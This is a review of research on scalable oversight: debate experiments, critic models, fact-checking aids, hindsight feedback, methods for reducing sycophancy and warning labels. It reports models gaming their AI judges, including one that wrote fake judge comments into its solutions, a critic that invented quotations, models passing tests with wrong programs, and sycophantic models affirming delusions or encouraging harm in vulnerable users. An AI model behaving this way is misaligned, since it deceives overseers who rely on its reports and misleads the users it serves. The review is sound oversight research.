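Judges were right 63.2% of the time before the COVID-19 debates and 70.1% of the time after them. If a rhetorical trick had the same 8.6-point effect in these debates, accuracy would be about 79% when only the truthful side used it and 61% when only the false side did. A trick used only by the false side could therefore cancel the whole benefit of debate. This is only an illustration, since the two experiments used different questions and debaters.

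If both debaters used the same trick equally well, the effects should roughly cancel. This would often happen in training, because developers usually have copies of one model debate each other. A technique is dangerous when it helps a false case more than a true one. For example, a debater with weak evidence might gain more from jargon than one who can point to a fingerprint. Participants who focused on physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some judges are harder to distract.

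Studies disagree about how accurate people are after a debate. Verdicts on the detective stories were right about half the time, compared with the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported. The material may explain the difference. The judges in Khan and colleagues' study saw verified quotations that could settle a question, whereas the detective stories had evidence that both sides could interpret and a suspect chosen because readers had found them suspicious.

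Liu and colleagues also had no consultancy and did not ask for a verdict before the debate. Their experiment therefore can't show whether debate helped, or whether the same tricks would have worked better without an opponent. To find out, researchers could give some people only the altered side's speeches and others the full exchange. If the opponent's replies reduced the effect of the tricks without removing it, debate would still be the safer method.

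### Judging an AI that is usually right

A consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time makes deception easy to measure, but it poorly represents a good chatbot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) argues that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not choose can make consultancy look weaker than it is. In open consultancy, the model argues for its own answer instead.

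If a model is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 75% of the time. That accuracy can look good, but the judge accepts every wrong answer, so the false positive rate is 100%. The judge's approval would be useless for training because right and wrong answers would earn the same reward.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first experiment, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model's own answer was right on three of every four questions.

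Participants were right about 56% of the time before the discussion and 71% afterwards, but they would have done better by copying the model. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-round debate. This made no significant difference to final accuracy overall (73%, compared with 69% in the other group). On the questions that the model got wrong, however, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, but it concerns the cases that matter most for exploitation. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI judges.

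The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4, but these did not help. People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without them.

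Researching the question made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. In the later part of the experiment, this happened despite a bonus of $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A typical AI answer contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident each time they confirmed one, even when it did not support the conclusion. Misleading or confusing search results could produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't prove that bias was the cause.

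Results from a small comparison group suggest that the AI influenced people's answers. Ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. But the researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

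Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the more optimistic results of *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022). In that study, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. The reanalysis found that participants who had longer conversations about factual questions were less likely to answer correctly. People may partly have succeeded in the original study by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone detecting a false argument, but it becomes less useful as models learn what people know.

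When they published, Recchia and colleagues knew of no oversight method that had beaten open consultancy in an experiment with human judges and a leading model. The experiments by Carro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues do not show that a method can do so, because the researchers told the AI which side to defend.

### Training a debater against an AI judge

The August 2026 paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a model by rewarding it for winning arguments. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. The model in training was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The tasks were mathematics problems, and the researchers used the known answers to measure accuracy but not to reward the model.

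In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution that was judged eight times, and its score was the fraction of times the solution was judged correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution. If the solution was judged correct six times out of eight, the writer scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. One trick was to write comments in the solution as if they came from the judge. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%.

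With a critic, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the model stayed accurate much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the true answers served as the reward. The lasting accuracy matters more than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The result depended on restricting the players. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by setting limits of up to 150 words. They warn that players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

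Even with a limit, the critic rarely conceded that a solution was right, although its instructions told it to. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Giving the writer a turn to reply made the weak judge more reliable, though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and it improved only slowly, so true criticism is not automatically persuasive.

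Elasky and colleagues identified a related condition in experiments without training. They tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Debate did not help in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge and the judge tended to repeat the criticism without testing it.

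These results don't establish what would happen with human judges. An AI judge can give eight verdicts on every solution without tiring, and its weaknesses differ from a person's. Carro and colleagues found that the same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. If the effect varies this much between AI judges, none of them is a safe substitute for people. A word limit that stops a critic from exploiting one AI judge might not stop a technique that works on people in 50 words.

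Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because a critic can point to a particular line and the judge can check it. The researchers had an answer key, which let them see when the judge was failing and adjust the rules. A developer who trained debaters on human verdicts about personal or political questions would see only which side people preferred.

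## Changes to how feedback is collected and used, and how well they work

Debate protects a judge by adding an opponent. Developers can also give raters better information, ask for their verdict later, correct the reward used in training, or rely less on human feedback. These remedies address different reasons why people approve of bad answers. Most studies measure whether ratings improve or the model agrees with users less often, and few check whether the resulting model misleads people less.

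### AI critics and their false alarms

Raters often approve of a wrong answer because they miss the mistake. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out mistakes. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT using a reward model that predicted these rankings. This is still RLHF, but because the contractors knew of at least one bug in each program, they could tell a critique that had found it from one that only sounded thorough.

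CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it also flagged trivial issues and reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

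The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques did so for 6% of answers rated flawless. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a plausible but mistaken criticism may have swayed some reviewers. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on critic-assisted ratings produces a better model. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

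OpenAI's later code reviewer accepts missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) give the quantity that a comment should maximise:

chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the chance that it is real exceeds 21%. For a bug that would waste ten minutes, the chance must exceed 75%.

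Letting the reviewer read the whole codebase and run programs helped it catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure how many comments were right, since a programmer may accept a bad suggestion or ignore a good one. Trębacz and colleagues also report that over 80% of reactions to the comments were positive, but these reactions measure user approval, which has the weaknesses that critics are meant to correct.

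Critics can also direct attention to the wrong problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save time.

### Evidence without a verdict

A critic may persuade a rater just as the original answer can. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for ways to help raters that avoid this. Raters checked the accuracy of sentences from Gemini's answers, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. The table shows how often raters were right on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident.

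| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus its reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Across all 280 sentences, search results and quotations raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding reasoning and verdicts brought no significant gain, because they helped when the fact-checker was right and hurt when it was wrong. This happened even though the instructions warned raters in several places that the AI's material could mislead them.

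The researchers got the best results by accepting the AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise using a majority vote of raters who had search results and quotations. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

In a later round with the same pool of raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and the version with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. Individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Practice probably explains much of this improvement, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

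The method has worked less well on harder material. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini on nine sets of questions. Dividing the work by confidence added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

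Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the AI was least confident. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the suggestions were correct and by 5.3 points when they were wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. The improvement came mostly from people adopting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones. Splitting questions into smaller parts raised accuracy by 25 points on long reading passages but did not improve it on tests of whether an AI was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts covered the conversation's topic but not the AI's honesty.

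### Asking after the outcome is known

A rater who checks every fact may still have to guess how a piece of advice will turn out. Liang and colleagues removed that guess from the training of their shopping assistants:

1. The assistant answers a customer's questions about three products.
2. A language model playing the customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A simulation reveals the result, for instance that the television does not have 8K resolution.
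4. The simulated customer compares two such episodes and says which service was better.
5. Training makes the preferred kind of conversation more common.

An assistant can earn a better immediate rating by raising false hopes, but a false promise gains nothing when feedback is based on a simulated result, because that result does not depend on what the assistant said. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate. An inaccurate simulation can still teach the assistant the wrong things, however.

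In the test with 200 people, this change sharply reduced regret and raised the value of people's decisions. That value was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable product was $600 scored 0.75.

The training carried over to other tasks to some extent. On a public test for made-up information, the original Llama 3 model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate satisfaction scored 0.43, and the hindsight version scored 0.50. Scores on a sycophancy measure, where lower is better, differed only slightly, at 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 in the same order.

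Later feedback works only if people discover the mistake. Shopping is a favourable case because a product list shows whether the customer got what they wanted, whereas nobody can check how a friendship would have gone if a chatbot had given different advice. In the human test, people who bought nothing learned nothing more. If training worked the same way, an assistant that wrongly put customers off a suitable product might never get a lower rating for it.

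### Training a model to agree less

If people prefer agreement, showing them more evidence or asking for their rating later may not change that preference, so developers can try to correct the model directly. Coirault (October 2026), in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, reported on one method for doing this, by de la Loza and Madisetti in *ACM AI Letters*. A drop in agreement is not enough to show that this kind of method works, because a model could also agree less by rejecting valid corrections, such as when a user rightly points out that it forgot a leap year.

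Methods that act on specific parts of a model may avoid this. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for this agreement. Attention heads are small components that move information from one part of the text to another. Disabling certain heads greatly reduced agreement with opinions stated by the user and left factual accuracy largely intact. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads was active and suppressed the model's original correct answer. A fix for one behaviour may therefore not fix the other.

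*« Tu as raison »* (Claessens, 2026) describes research in which flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement could each be adjusted separately. If that holds in commercial models, developers could reduce sycophantic agreement without losing justified agreement.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist users may also resist good reasons to change its answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* raises a similar concern, that reducing sycophancy could make a model respond less to context in general. A fair test would therefore count how often the model resists users who are right as well as how often it gives in to users who are wrong.

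Warmth is harder to preserve because common measures of sycophancy count it as a fault. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to show that the writer had listened, following an established guide to receptive conversation. A standard set of sycophancy indicators then flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. Training against those indicators could therefore make a model colder without changing its advice.

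Making a model less sycophantic does not make it safer in every respect. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), researchers added a signal to a model's internal activity during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. The signal's direction determined whether the model became less or more sycophantic. But the model did not consistently refuse more of 296 harmful requests when it was less sycophantic.

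Yang and colleagues found that most sycophancy is already present before preference training. If they are right, even perfect preference data would leave much of it in place unless later training reversed it.

### AI judges and automatic checks

Developers can avoid some human weaknesses by using an AI judge. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge and revise answers. The model does not get tired and has no pride at stake in a dispute. But people still choose the principles, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that some well-meant criteria can increase inappropriate agreement.

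AI judges also have biases, such as the preference for long criticisms in DeepMind's debate training, and they can be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examines AI judges that reject programs which do what the user asked. Using such verdicts as rewards discourages correct answers. Trębacz and colleagues consider some oversensitivity acceptable in training, but warn that a model pushed too hard to satisfy a strict checker may become overly cautious or write in a stylised way.

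AI-written training data can pass on sycophancy even if none of the examples are sycophantic. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied training in which one "teacher" model supplies the preferred answers and another supplies the rejected ones. The more sycophantic the first teacher was relative to the second, the more sycophantic the trained model became. This happened with all seven training methods tested, and with data on neutral topics, where a filter for flattering or overly agreeable answers would find little to remove. Measuring the teachers' sycophancy before using them would be a better precaution than filtering.

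Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program that runs the model's code against tests or compares its result with a known answer. A persuasive explanation does not increase the reward. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the remaining errors misled people less often.

The tests have to be good, however, or a model can learn to pass them with wrong programs, as the same team's programming model did. *Aletheia* (2026) notes that programs with suitable tests are scarce even in competitive programming, and that writing tests by hand on a large scale is impractical. Automatically generated tests often leave gaps, and it is hard to specify what an open-ended task should produce. A model can instead be used to predict whether code is correct without running it, but that model is again a learned judge, which another model could exploit. Advice about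 relationships usually can't be checked by running tests.

### Warnings and advice to users

Warnings are meant to make people more resistant to a model's influence without changing the model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested them on 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot about a real conflict. The chatbot always took their side, and a banner stayed above the chat throughout. One version of the banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and had no detectable effect. A second added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. A third also said that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

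The table compares the two stronger warnings with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

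People who were warned thought slightly less of the chatbot but were about as convinced by it. The warnings did not change how understood and cared for people felt, and those feelings may be part of how flattery works. People may also believe that a warning applies only to others.

Any protection is probably modest, but the experiment does not rule it out. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the 95% confidence intervals for feeling in the right include reductions as large as 0.19 and 0.20.

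Ibrahim and colleagues cite two other studies with similar results. In an experiment by Marvel and Ju, warning labels did not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Puppart and Aru found that a short course in AI literacy did not reduce reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a user who weighs all evidence perfectly. Continued sycophancy can still make this user very confident in a false belief. According to *CoMPASS* (2026), which summarises the result, neither warning the user nor stopping the chatbot from inventing facts is enough to prevent this. A chatbot limited to true statements can still choose the ones that support what the user already suspects. The model shows that this can happen in principle, but not how often it happens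 to real people.

Advice on how to use a chatbot may help more than a warning about it. Yao and colleagues describe earlier research in which models were more sycophantic when users made statements, sounded certain or wrote in the first person. Rephrasing the prompt as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. A user might therefore ask "Is this contract clause enforceable?" instead of writing "I'm sure this clause is enforceable".

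Asking for honesty partway through a conversation may work only briefly. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) describes a small test with simulated users, in which models were told to "be honest" after they had begun to affirm a delusion. The models challenged the delusion, then returned to affirming it within a few turns. The same models criticised the claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation, so asking in a new chat may give a better second opinion than asking again in the old one.

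### What developers test before release

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, but it now publishes some results. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. OpenAI also worked with mental-health professionals on an evaluation of whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed the company's safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

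Outside researchers have also found improvements. Digital Trends mentions a study involving City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. These tests measure what a model writes, not what people go on to believe or do.

Whether a change reduces sycophancy depends on how sycophancy is defined. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) that researchers and companies use the word for agreeing with false claims, praising excessively and withholding criticism. A model can improve on one of these and stay the same on the others.

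According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, OpenAI's update of 29 October 2026 made GPT-6's answers shorter and less flattering for people who use ChatGPT free or on the cheap Go plan, but did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Removing compliments such as "Excellent question!" makes a chatbot less tiresome, but it could leave one-sided facts in place, which entrenched opinions more than validation did in experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

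*CoMPASS* notes that most sycophancy tests consist of a single exchange, whereas the models in Luthra's test went back to affirming delusions over several turns. Standard tests also missed the model that Williams and colleagues trained, which encouraged harmful wishes only in a small group of simulated users. To catch such a model, a developer would have to test it in long conversations with simulated users who show the signs of vulnerability it has learned to recognise.
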